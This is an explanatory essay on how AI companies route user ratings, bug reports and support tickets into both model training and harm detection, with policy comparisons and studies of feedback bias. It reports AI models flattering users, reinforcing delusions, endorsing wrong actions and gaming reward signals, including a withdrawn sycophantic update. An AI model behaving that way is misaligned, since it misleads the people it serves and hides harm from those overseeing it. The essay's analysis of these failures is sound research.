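# When one user feedback channel serves as both training signal and harm detector

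## Why would a company use the same feedback for training and for finding harm?

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants collect reactions from their users. Each answer usually has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, often with a comment box, and users can also file bug reports or contact a support desk. Any route by which users' reactions reach the company is a feedback channel. Engineers use this feedback to improve the next version of the model, the program that writes the answers. The same feedback is also one of the main ways the company finds out that the current version is hurting someone.

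Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller she can take with her blood thinner, and it gives a dose that is far too high. She checks with a pharmacist, then presses thumbs-down and writes that the dose would have been dangerous for her. Her message could go into a training set as one more example of an answer that a user disliked. It could go onto a quality dashboard, where it would slightly raise the week's share of negative ratings. Or it could go to a safety investigator, who would ask whether the chatbot gives other people the same dose and whether anyone has taken it. A company could do all three, but only the investigator would have to read what she wrote.

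Her thumbs-down and her comment are explicit feedback, because she gave them on purpose. Implicit feedback is a reaction that the company infers from behaviour. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta built the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they logged both sorts: thumbs, hearts and written comments, but also whether the user carried on with the conversation within ten minutes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched chat logs for people who rephrase a request, point out a mistake or ask for something that was missing. Such people are trying to get a better answer, not to rate anything, yet their turns amounted to more than half of what users wrote in the later stages of long conversations. Buttons get far less use. On Meta's AI chatbot only about 0.1% of messages receive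 a heart, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. (They call hearts implicit feedback, but a user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the heart, which is a deliberate act.)

Either kind of feedback is a training signal when a company uses it to make a model produce more of what scores well. It is a harm detector when someone uses it to find out whether, where and how often the product hurts people.

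### How a rating changes a model

Han and colleagues' work with hearts is a clear example. They took a million responses from live traffic, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and labelled a response 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not. On these examples they trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how well users will rate a response. Theirs puts out a probability p that a response will get a heart. For each example with label s, the training procedure computes a penalty,

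−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)],

and adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty smaller. The penalty is close to zero when the prediction was confident and right, and it grows without limit when the prediction was confident and wrong.

Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no user has seen, which makes such sparse ratings useful. The chat model then wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers updated the chat model towards the best-scoring one, over roughly ten thousand steps. Two more reward models, trained on expert annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The hearts score had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another.

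OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty update that flattered users, describes the same basic loop for ChatGPT. Engineers give the model a prompt, rate its responses against a set of reward signals and make the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

A company can also skip the reward model, sort past answers into those that pleased users and those that annoyed them, and train the chat model towards the first group and away from the second. Nie and colleagues fitted models that predict thumbs-up and continued conversation, but judged them too easy to game as a direct target and used them only to help rank candidate answers for a training set.

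Each of these routes eventually reduces the woman's message to a single digit. Nie and colleagues' list of signals includes even written feedback as a probability that the user will write any comment. A complaint that the dose was dangerous would get the same label as a complaint that the answer was too long.

### What each use needs

That loss is less of a problem for training, which needs many cheap labels that rank better responses above worse ones but tolerates a lot of error in any single label. Nie and colleagues tested this with paid annotators, three to each pair of responses. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on pairs with a label drawn at random from the three. On test pairs with full agreement, the two models picked the preferred response 70.9% and 71.0% of the time. The disagreements cancelled out, but errors that all lean the same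 way do not, and user ratings have many of those.

Training data also doesn't need to reflect how often things actually happen. Han and colleagues deliberately raised the share of hearts in their data from about 0.1% to 10% so that the reward model would have enough examples to learn from. Nie and colleagues applied safety and privacy filters to their traffic, removed near-duplicate prompts and capped each character's share of conversations at 3%. These steps are sensible for training, but nearly all of them would ruin a harm detector. Ten almost identical complaints in one week are redundant as training examples, but they may alert an investigator to a spreading problem. A safety filter is also likely to remove some of the conversations an investigator would most want to read.

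Public health agencies have worked on detection for much longer than AI companies have, and the guidelines of the CDC, the US public health agency, for judging disease surveillance systems carry over well. Two quantities matter most. Sensitivity is the share of actual cases that the system picks up. Predictive value is the share of reported cases that turn out to be real. Put together, they give the number of reports:

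reports = harms × sensitivity ÷ predictive value.

The company sees the number of reports but wants to know the number of harms. Suppose that every report is genuine, that 1,000 people come to harm in a month and that 5% of them complain. The company gets 50 reports. After an update it gets 40. From the count alone, the company cannot tell whether harm has fallen to 800 cases or whether there are still 1,000 and only 4% of people now complain.

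According to the CDC's guidelines, a system that misses most cases can still track a trend, provided its sensitivity "remains reasonably constant over time". So a harm detector needs a stable, known relation between reports and harms more than it needs a large number of reports. A company can learn that relation only from an outside source, as epidemiologists do when they check case reports against medical records. It also has to know who is missing, since some groups of users may hardly ever write in. Keeping the relation stable is harder than learning it when the company keeps changing the product, and training on the complaints is one of the things that can disrupt it.

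Rare, severe harms are hard to detect from feedback totals. Han and colleagues compared their versions in an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and others keep the old one. With a million prompts in each group and about a thousand hearts in the baseline group, a 9.7% rise in hearts was barely statistically significant. Now suppose that a model gives a dangerous dose once in 100,000 prompts and that one victim in twenty reports it. A test of that size would produce half a report on average, and a model twice as dangerous would produce one. No dashboard will catch that difference, but a person who reads a single credible comment might. In a training set of a million examples, the same comment would barely change the model.

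### Why companies share the channel anyway

The most obvious reason is cost, since the buttons already exist and each rating arrives with the conversation attached. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which sets out the company's rules for consumer accounts, says that when a user gives a thumbs rating, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback to analyse how well its services work, do research and train models. One stored record can serve all of these purposes. Anthropic also removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback. This protects privacy, but an investigator working from that copy alone presumably couldn't write back to the woman with the blood thinner.

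A rating or complaint can also give a company permission to train on conversations it otherwise could not use. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that if a user who has opted out of training gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that Anthropic does not train on business customers' data by default, but may train on the chats and coding sessions if a customer reports a bug or gives a rating.

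User feedback also appeals to companies because it comes from real use. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow guidelines do not share the goals and circumstances of ordinary users, so a model that pleases annotators may still disappoint the public. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, write that a company can convincingly simulate a programmer's computer for a coding model to practise on, but that the programmer is much harder to simulate. Cursor therefore trains its Composer model on how real users respond, and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

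The strongest reason is that the company wants to fix the faults users report. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If a user reports that the model recommended a dangerous dose, it would be odd to keep that report from the people who could stop the model from doing it again. Jackson and colleagues go further and argue that training on live reactions is self-correcting. If the model finds a way to score well without doing good work, real users will be annoyed, and their reactions will alert the company to the problem.

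That argument is fairly convincing for code, where the user soon finds out that the program does not run. But it depends on the user noticing the problem. If the woman had not gone to the pharmacist, she might well have pressed thumbs-up. Users can also like an answer for the same reason it is harmful. Liu and colleagues found that prompts which led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when they read those prompts, they saw people thanking the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

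### Three kinds of double use

Training on reports is the most direct way to use feedback twice. The woman's thumbs-down helps change the model, and the company keeps watching thumbs-downs to see how the changed model behaves.

A company can also keep the reports out of training and use them to choose which model to launch. Han and colleagues ran ten versions of Meta's chat model through their reward model and found that its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. They recommend using the reward model to screen releases, alongside separate checks on safety and factual accuracy. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings in small A/B tests before a launch, and it had also used them as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. Even without training on the reports, a company that tries ten candidates and launches the one with the fewest complaints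 is selecting for few complaints, whatever the reason for them.

The remaining use of reports is to measure whether harm has fallen. Cursor reports that dissatisfied follow-up messages dropped by 3.13% in an A/B test of Composer, and it also trains on user reactions of this sort. OpenAI instead tests new models on conversations that users had flagged. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than the previous model on difficult conversations flagged for factual errors. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked both whether the model made any error in such conversations and whether it repeated the error the user had flagged, and cautioned that these cases do not represent ordinary traffic.

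Re-running the questions behind old complaints has an advantage, since users' willingness to complain can't change between the two measurements. But it covers only the errors that somebody noticed. It can also favour the new model. If the flagged answers came from the baseline model, the questions were chosen because that model got them wrong, so a new model with the same overall error rate would look better on them.

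A company can do any one of these things without the others, and some may do more damage than others. The question is whether a company that trains on its users' complaints, or uses them to choose models, can still tell from those complaints how many people its product is hurting. If it can't, the next question is how much it would cost to keep harm detection separate from training and model selection.

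## Where do ratings, bug reports and support tickets go?

The woman with the blood thinner has pressed thumbs-down and written a comment. What the company may do with her comment depends on whose chatbot she used, whether the account was private or her employer's, and which button or form she chose. Five of the largest AI companies publish rules on this. All five sets of rules allow training on at least some of what users tell the company, and none promises that a thumbs-down will reach someone who works on safety.

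The companies publish their rules on feedback in privacy notices and help pages, and most have several sets. Anthropic has separate rules for personal and business accounts on its chatbot, Claude, and its *Data usage* covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. OpenAI deals with ratings and support chats together, while its *AI phone support* covers callers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers the Gemini chatbot, and its *What happens when you send feedback* covers Gemini Notebook, which works with documents that the user uploads. Microsoft has one set of rules for the Copilot chatbot that individuals use and another for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version inside Word and Excel. Naidu (2025) points out in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that feedback falls into a broad category in Meta's *Privacy Policy* for people's interactions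 with its AI.

The table gives the rules the companies had published by August 2026. "Not stated" means the rules for that channel do not settle the point.

| Channel | What the company collects | How long it keeps it | May it train on it? | Does that override an opt-out? | Stated route to a safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude thumbs, personal accounts | Whole conversation | Up to 5 years | Yes | Not stated | None |
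| Anthropic: Claude thumbs and bug reports, business accounts | Whole conversation | Up to 5 years | Yes | Yes, it overrides the default of no training | None |
| Anthropic: Claude Code /feedback command | Whole conversation, including code | 5 years | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic: Claude Code session survey | Rating; transcript only if the user agrees | Transcript up to 6 months | No | No | None |
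| OpenAI: ChatGPT thumbs | Whole conversation | Not stated | Yes | Yes | None for ratings; separate reporting tool |
| OpenAI: support chat | Support conversation | Not stated | Yes, if the user allows training | No | Not stated |
| OpenAI: phone support | Recording and transcript | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Line cannot take safety reports; callers must use another form |
| Google: Gemini feedback | Feedback and related chats, with their files | Up to 3 years | Yes | Yes | "Specially trained teams" review it |
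| Google: Gemini Notebook thumbs | Prompts, sources, uploads and outputs | Up to 3 years | Yes, except work and school accounts | Yes, with the same exception | Same teams, with the same exception |
| Meta: feedback to Meta's AI | Feedback and messages | Case by case | Yes | Unclear | General safety use only |
| Microsoft: Copilot for individuals | Not stated | Not stated for feedback; conversations 18 months | Yes, in aggregate | Not stated | Flag icon for harmful content; no team named |
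| Microsoft: 365 Copilot thumbs | Prompt and response; files and logs with permission | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |

### A rating can cancel an opt-out

Rating a ChatGPT response overrides the user's choice to turn training off. Google's exception for feedback on Gemini is broader. While the Keep Activity setting is off, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and does not train its models on them. But if the user sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, including any files or data from connected apps that they contain, and may use all of this to develop its machine-learning technologies. A user who complains about one answer may therefore also give Google unrelated chats from the previous day.

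An investigator would often want that context, since the dangerous dose may make sense only in light of something the woman typed an hour earlier. But people who turn training off probably care about privacy more than most, and some may stop giving feedback once they learn how much context goes with it. The company's count would then leave out their complaints, however often the product harms them.

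Other policies are less clear. Anthropic says it may train on feedback from personal accounts, but not whether that includes feedback from someone who has turned training off. Microsoft lets individuals keep their Copilot conversations out of training, but does not say how rating a response affects that choice. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024), which announced training on consumer data, gives an "aggregated set" of thumbs ratings as an example of what its models could learn from. Aggregation reveals less about each person, but it also removes what they complained about.

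Meta's rules fit this pattern least closely. Meta says the labels in its training data may include human ratings, but it doesn't specify whether users or paid annotators gave them. Some businesses use Meta's AI to answer customers. Those customers can type /feedback, and Meta may use both the feedback and the messages to improve its AI. Another command deletes the current conversation for the customer, the business and Meta, so a customer who clears an upsetting chat may also erase evidence of harm. According to Meta's *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*, people in Europe can use a form to object to Meta's use of their data for AI.

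Removing names from feedback, as Anthropic does, also makes it harder to count how many people reported a problem. The company doesn't combine feedback with the person's other conversations, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. An investigator who has only copies without names or account links may not be able to tell whether ten complaints about the same dose came from ten people or one. The investigator also couldn't see whether a user came back a week later and described being in hospital.

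Employers can also limit feedback. On business plans, Anthropic lets the customer's account owners turn off the thumbs buttons, and administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot can do the same. If a company receives no feedback from a hospital that uses its product, the product may be working well there, or an administrator may have turned off the button. Copilot administrators can also read an employee's feedback with the employee's name on it, and delete it, so an employee who asked about an illness might well prefer not to complain. Gemini Notebook has the strictest rule. For work and school accounts, Google neither trains on prompts, uploads and responses nor lets human reviewers read them, even after a thumbs-down. This protects confidential documents, but it also prevents investigators from reading the exchange that a user complained about.

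### How the rules for Claude Code changed

Claude Code users can type /feedback (formerly /bug) to send Anthropic a complaint along with the whole conversation, including code. They can also post the problem on a public bug tracker. In late summer 2025, Anthropic changed what it promised about these reports.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Data usage* said that Anthropic might use the reports to fix bugs and improve Claude Code, but would not train generative models on them. Anthropic would store transcripts for only 30 days because they could be sensitive. The document also listed "clear policies against using feedback for model training" among its privacy safeguards.

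In the next version, Anthropic wrote that it may use the reports to improve its products and services, and that it keeps the transcripts for five years, about sixty times as long as before. A search index held the old wording on 24 August 2025 and the new wording on 12 September, so Anthropic changed it between those dates. It may well have done so on 28 August, the date it gives for a wider change to Claude Code. Until then, it had not trained on users' code or prompts by default. From that day, people with personal accounts could choose whether to allow such training, and existing users had until 8 October to decide.

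The old wording said that Anthropic might use feedback to improve its products and services but would not train generative models on it. Anthropic kept the first part and removed the second, without adding that it does train on the reports. Improving a product can simply mean fixing a crash. Anthropic's general rules for business accounts do allow training on coding sessions when a customer reports a bug, though they don't mention the Claude Code command by name. Users can no longer rely on the old promise, but it isn't clear to outsiders whether anything changed in practice.

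The change both helps and hurts harm detection. Suppose Claude Code writes a billing program with a fault that wipes customer records at the end of the year. Under the thirty-day limit, an investigator who starts in January would find that Anthropic had already deleted every report from the autumn, including any from a programmer who had spotted the fault early. If Anthropic keeps reports for five years, the investigator can still read them. But the change also removes the old promise, which gave some assurance that nobody had trained the model to draw fewer of these reports.

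The 30 days had been an exception at Anthropic anyway. In 2024 the company kept data from feedback and bug reports for ten years, and it now keeps that data for five.

Claude Code also has a survey, with different rules. The program occasionally asks how Claude is doing in the current session, and Anthropic records the rating but nothing else from the session. The program may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, the program removes recognisable passwords used by programs and uploads the transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. Anthropic says neither the answers nor the transcripts can be used to train its models.

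The survey is the only channel in the table with a ban on training that covers every user. Another advantage is that Anthropic asks for a reaction instead of waiting for someone to complain. The survey is also on by default for everyone, while the /feedback command is off by default for people who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

Still, the survey falls short as a harm detector. Ratings alone could show that sessions went worse in the week after a release, but not that the agent had deleted somebody's files. To learn that, Anthropic needs the transcript. Many users will decline to share it, and organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to store none of their data never see the second question. The ban also covers only training, so Anthropic could still use the survey scores to choose between models. And the survey doesn't change the user's general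 training setting, so a user who allows training there has presumably allowed it for the same session.

### Who reads a support ticket?

A support ticket gives a user the most room to describe what happened. At OpenAI, a virtual assistant answers first, and a human may join if it cannot resolve the problem, according to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*. The company asks users for the steps that led to the problem, the time it occurred, their browser version and screenshots. It also asks them to leave out personal or sensitive data. These instructions suit someone who can't log in, but the woman with the blood thinner would have to mention her medication for her complaint to make sense. Google also asks people to leave sensitive information out of their feedback on Gemini Notebook.

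She would do worse by phone. OpenAI runs an automated telephone line in the United States, Canada and Australia for general questions, and callers don't need an account. OpenAI may keep the recordings and transcripts and use them to train its models. But the line cannot accept a report about a safety issue, pass the caller to a person or start an escalation. It can only direct her to the reporting tool inside ChatGPT or to a web form, and OpenAI warns callers not to assume that their call has created a report. If she hangs up and does nothing more, her account of the dose may end up as training data without ever having counted as a safety report. (OpenAI says that it may also keep calls for safety and abuse prevention, but not that anyone searches them for injuries.)

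In June 2026, OpenAI's rules on training did not mention support chats. By mid-August, OpenAI had added that it may use them to improve its services, including its models, if the user has training switched on. A thumbs-down in ChatGPT overrides that setting, so a user who has training switched off and wants to report harm without handing the conversation over for training would do better to open a support chat, though few are likely to know that.

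*Improving support with every interaction at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025) is a rare company account of what happens inside a support desk. The desk handles millions of requests a year. Its staff mark good and bad exchanges, which become automated tests that run continuously on the live support system to steer how its AI answers. Classifiers check the answers for tone, correctness and compliance with policy. Staff also build new classifiers when they notice a pattern, and they contribute datasets for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

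These models seem to be the ones that answer support requests. OpenAI does not say that the datasets contain customers' own words, or that they go into ChatGPT. But OpenAI does improve the assistant that first reads a complaint based on how it performed on earlier support work. The assistant scores well on the tests by solving the issue politely, clearly and consistently. It might politely and clearly advise the woman to consult a doctor, then close the chat, when passing her message on would be more useful. The system could also help her. An employee who saw three similar complaints about medicines could build a classifier to find the rest, although OpenAI gives no example of this.

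A companion piece, *Empowering teams to unlock insights faster at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025), describes how the company's product teams use support tickets. Classifiers sort millions of tickets by product area and theme, and a research assistant built on GPT-5 summarises the raw text. A manager can ask what is driving tickets this quarter and get a report within minutes on how common each problem is. Staff found that the early results agreed with manual sorting and custom statistical models, though OpenAI gives no figures. After the launch of GPT-5, product teams had the main themes in days instead of weeks.

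This does detect problems, and it does much more than count thumbs. But the problems OpenAI mentions are a faulty sign-up process for connecting other software and slow image generation. Sorting by theme works best for problems that many customers share. Somebody needs to individually read a ticket like the one from Allan Brooks, who wrote to OpenAI in 2025 after a weeks-long delusion that ChatGPT's answers had reinforced. His ticket would barely register in a report on the quarter's most common problems unless one of the themes was injury to users, and OpenAI doesn't say whether one is.

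Other companies are also making AI the first point of contact for support. In May 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, Meta's terms began to mention a 24-hour support assistant for account and privacy problems. In the same update, Meta disclosed that it uses people's interactions with Meta AI to improve its AI. People who use Gemini Notebook at work are supposed to contact their own administrator, who can then open a case with Google, so a user reporting harm would have to convince their employer before Google heard about it.

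### Conversations that the company flags itself

Besides relying on complaints, companies run software to find conversations that break their rules, and different terms apply to what it finds. When Anthropic's systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. It may therefore keep the text of a rated chat more than twice as long as the text of a flagged one, and the software's scores longer than either.

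Flagged conversations also fall under a different training rule. Anthropic may use them to get better at detecting violations, which includes training models for its Safeguards team, the group that enforces the policy. Anthropic lists this use separately from the user's choice to allow training, so it appears to apply even to people who have refused. A thumbs-down may help train Claude, whereas the stated purpose of training on a flagged chat is to improve misuse detection. This is better for detection, because the company improves the detector without teaching the chatbot to avoid it. But a detector trained mainly on conversations it has already flagged will learn little about the violations it missed.

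Anthropic has tightened these rules for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it has kept all prompts to and responses from these models for 30 days since 9 June 2026, for trust and safety purposes, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic says customers on Microsoft's cloud who had arranged for no storage must open a separate subscription to use these models.

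Google and Microsoft also don't let users opt out of safety review. Google uses chats to protect its users and the public, with help from human reviewers, even when the Keep Activity setting is off. Microsoft reviews some conversations when it suspects a breach of its code of conduct.

Most of these systems look for misconduct by users, and may catch someone who asks for help with a weapon or a fraud. The woman with the blood thinner broke no rule, and software that looks for violations would probably classify her question, correctly, as an ordinary one about a painkiller. Without a complaint, someone would have to check the answers to find her case.

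Google does describe such a check. Its reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, which could catch a dangerous dose that the user never noticed. But the reviewers also write better responses, which Google uses to improve its models, so the same reading serves both detection and training. If Google draws a new random sample of chats each time, the share judged harmful remains a fair measure of the current model, even after training on earlier samples, but Google does not say how it picks the chats. A small random sample would also miss most rare faults.

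### What the rules leave out

Almost everything in the table is a permission. Anthropic, for example, says that it may train on rated conversations, which could mean all of them, a small selection or none. Firmer evidence that companies train on user reactions comes from Meta's papers, Cursor's account of Composer and OpenAI's account of the update it withdrew, all of which describe what engineers did.

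The companies say much less about harm detection. Google makes the most definite statement of the five, that specially trained teams review feedback. It says human review helps it identify, address and report problems, and that the law sometimes requires this. But Google does not say what training the reviewers have, how soon they read a message or what they do with one that describes an injury. Microsoft asks people to flag harmful content and says only that it will continue to review their feedback. In its rules for ratings, Anthropic mentions analysis and research, which could include looking for harm, but it does not mention anyone who does this.

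None of the five discloses what share of written comments a person reads, who decides whether a complaint is about harm or quality, or whether a complaint about harm stays out of the training data until someone has looked into it. The work may still be happening. OpenAI, for example, has a separate form for safety issues and presumably has people who read the submissions. Companies also have a fair reason to keep some details private, since a full description of their monitoring would help people evade it. Laws that require reports of serious incidents may make some of this information public.

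Users can currently find out how long Anthropic or Google may keep a complaint about a dangerous dose, and often whether the company may train on it, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone there will read it.

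## Which harms do users report, and which do they miss?

Suppose that a company does pay someone to read every complaint. That person would still hear only of harms that a user noticed, blamed on the chatbot and took the trouble to report. The share of actual harms that reaches the company, which is the channel's sensitivity, is therefore a product of three fractions:

sensitivity = share who notice × share of those who blame the product × share of those who write in.

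If half of the people whom a chatbot harms notice the harm, half of those blame the chatbot, and one in ten of those complains, the sensitivity is 2.5%. A bigger button or a simpler form can raise only the share who complain. Even if everyone who blamed the chatbot complained, the company would hear of only a quarter of the harms. The woman with the blood thinner did all three, but she needed a pharmacist to notice the harm.

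### Few people rate, and they choose when

Companies seldom publish how often people rate answers. The clearest figure is still from Han and colleagues at Meta, who found that users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. Even when ratings are rare, a large company can collect many of them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a year of feedback, but it does not report what share of all conversations people rated.

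The low rating rate is a problem mainly because users choose whether to rate. A small random sample can be informative, as when pollsters survey a thousand people out of millions. But chatbot users have more reason to rate a conversation when it obviously fails, and Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations may over-represent problems as a result. Someone who asked a quick question and left with a plausible wrong answer has no reason to come back and rate it.

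Users complain in the conversation much more often than through a feedback button, because they don't have to stop and find the button. Praise was rare in the 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand. Users were mostly reacting to poor answers. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

Finding these complaints automatically is harder. When the researchers gave the same task to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, it found only 36% of the feedback they had marked, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Newer models would probably do better, but even a perfect program could find complaints only from people who realised during the conversation that something was wrong.

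### A week of Claude conversations

To learn what complaints leave out, someone has to look at conversations that nobody complained about. Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define disempowerment in a situation as the extent to which a person's beliefs about it are false, or the person's judgements or actions do not fit their own values.

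A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. They distinguished three kinds of disempowerment potential. Reality distortion potential is severe when, for example, the model confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. Value judgment distortion potential arises when users let the model decide who is right or wrong, and action distortion potential arises when they let it make personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

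A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical work. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, though that is a fairly generous standard on a four-level scale. The first filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so Opus never graded the rest.

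Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential daily. Ratings would reveal very few of them. A million conversations would include 760 such cases, and if users rated one conversation in a thousand regardless of content, the company would on average get less than one rating from those 760.

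The cases also cluster in certain subjects. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers rate more readily than people asking about relationships, the ratings will come mostly from conversations where these cases are rare.

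In the distorting conversations, the model seldom invented a claim from nothing. More often it agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, and the user came back with a bigger claim. These users had asked for confirmation and got it, and most people don't complain about that. Some of the heavily dependent users did express distress, but it was about message limits or losing a conversation, which would look to a product manager like demand for the product.

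### Users often approve of distorting conversations

Sharma and colleagues then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings across different groups of their half a million rated conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share than average. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subject areas.

They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In some conversations, users had visibly adopted a false belief, and some of them had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. These conversations also got more thumbs-up than average. In others, users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its judgement against their own values. Many of those users said they regretted it, for instance after sending a message written by the model that didn't sound like them. The share of thumbs-up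 in these conversations was well below average.

The same feedback button can pick up harms that users notice but gives a misleading signal about harms they don't. People who regret a message know that something went wrong, whereas people who have come to believe in a conspiracy think the chatbot has helped them see the truth. Most of those in the study went on believing it.

Part of this split comes from how the researchers identified the two groups. They relied on what users wrote, and they counted expressed regret as one sign that an action had gone against someone's values. People who had just written that they regretted listening to Claude would probably not then give it a thumbs-up. Likewise, the signs of a false belief included messages thanking Claude for opening the user's eyes. The comparison cannot show how people rate a conversation if they regret it a month later and never mention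 it. For the same reason, Sharma and colleagues treat their counts of actual harm in the December sample as lower bounds. They found an adopted false belief in 0.048% of conversations and a regretted or misaligned action in 0.018%.

The ratings also don't prove that users like distortion itself. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the same users might have rated a more honest one even higher. This seriously limits what the ratings can show about users' preferences. It matters less for harm detection, because a company that searched only its thumbs-downs would miss distorted conversations that got a thumbs-up, whatever the reason for the rating.

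### A reward model that was nearly indifferent

The researchers also tested whether a reward model used in training, which they call a preference model, gives higher scores to the answers users prefer. Anthropic had trained the model, which was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers generated 3,600 conversations in which a model might take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to make it do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled every response as disempowering or not. The test used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model favours. If it favoured disempowering responses, they would make up a larger share of the selected responses as N grew.

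With the real reward model, the share of disempowering answers stayed close to its starting rate. For comparison, the researchers also ran two artificial reward models, one that always chose a disempowering answer when it could and one that always avoided them. The labels were noisy, and Opus sometimes judged near-identical responses differently, so the test may have missed a modest effect.

The slant in the raw thumbs ratings did not show up strongly in that reward model, which is mildly reassuring about training. But on these prompts, the model's scores were almost useless for telling whether an answer was disempowering, and that is bad news for anyone who hopes to use a reward model's scores as an alarm.

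### Ratings as a record of the past

To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps those longer than ordinary ones. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, not long after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

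The researchers decline to blame the new models for the increase because it built up over several months, whereas a fault in a new model should show up at once. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings. The model may also have improved at everything else, so that fewer people complain about basic failures and the remaining problems make up a larger share of the feedback.

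Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. In 600 of them, the user is complaining about a basic failure such as broken code, and 50 of the others, or 5% of the total, have disempowerment potential. A better model then cuts the basic failures to 100, which leaves 500 rated conversations. The share with disempowerment potential doubles to 10%, although there are still only 50 of them.

Sharma and colleagues found that people had begun to talk to Claude more about risky subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change of topic cannot account for the whole increase. The effect in the example may still have contributed, because it can also occur within a subject. If users stop complaining about factual slips in health answers, worrying conversations will make up more of the remaining health feedback. Only repeated random samples of all conversations could show whether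 it did, and the December sample covers a single week.

### People rate flattery higher even when everyone has to rate

Rating Claude with a thumbs up or down is voluntary, and people who enjoy being told they are right may be more likely to do it. An experiment can rule out this explanation by asking every participant for a rating. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,604 participants in total. They studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, in advice about personal conflicts.

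The researchers tested eleven AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where readers had decided that the writer had. In 51% of these cases, the models told the writer they had not behaved badly.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict of this kind and then saw either a reply that took the user's side or one that agreed with the human verdict. In the other experiment, 800 people talked with a model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set up the model to be either sycophantic or not. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales, and people in the first experiment answered as if they were the user.

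| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with the others | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that compared the two models by their average rating would have chosen the one that made people less willing to apologise. Because everyone gave a rating, differences in who chooses to give feedback can't explain the preference for flattery.

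The harm in these experiments was mild because the researchers deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts. Right after the conversation, they measured what participants intended to do, so they did not find out whether any friendships suffered or whether participants would have lowered their ratings later. A thumbs button has the same weakness, since people usually press it before they have seen the results of the advice.

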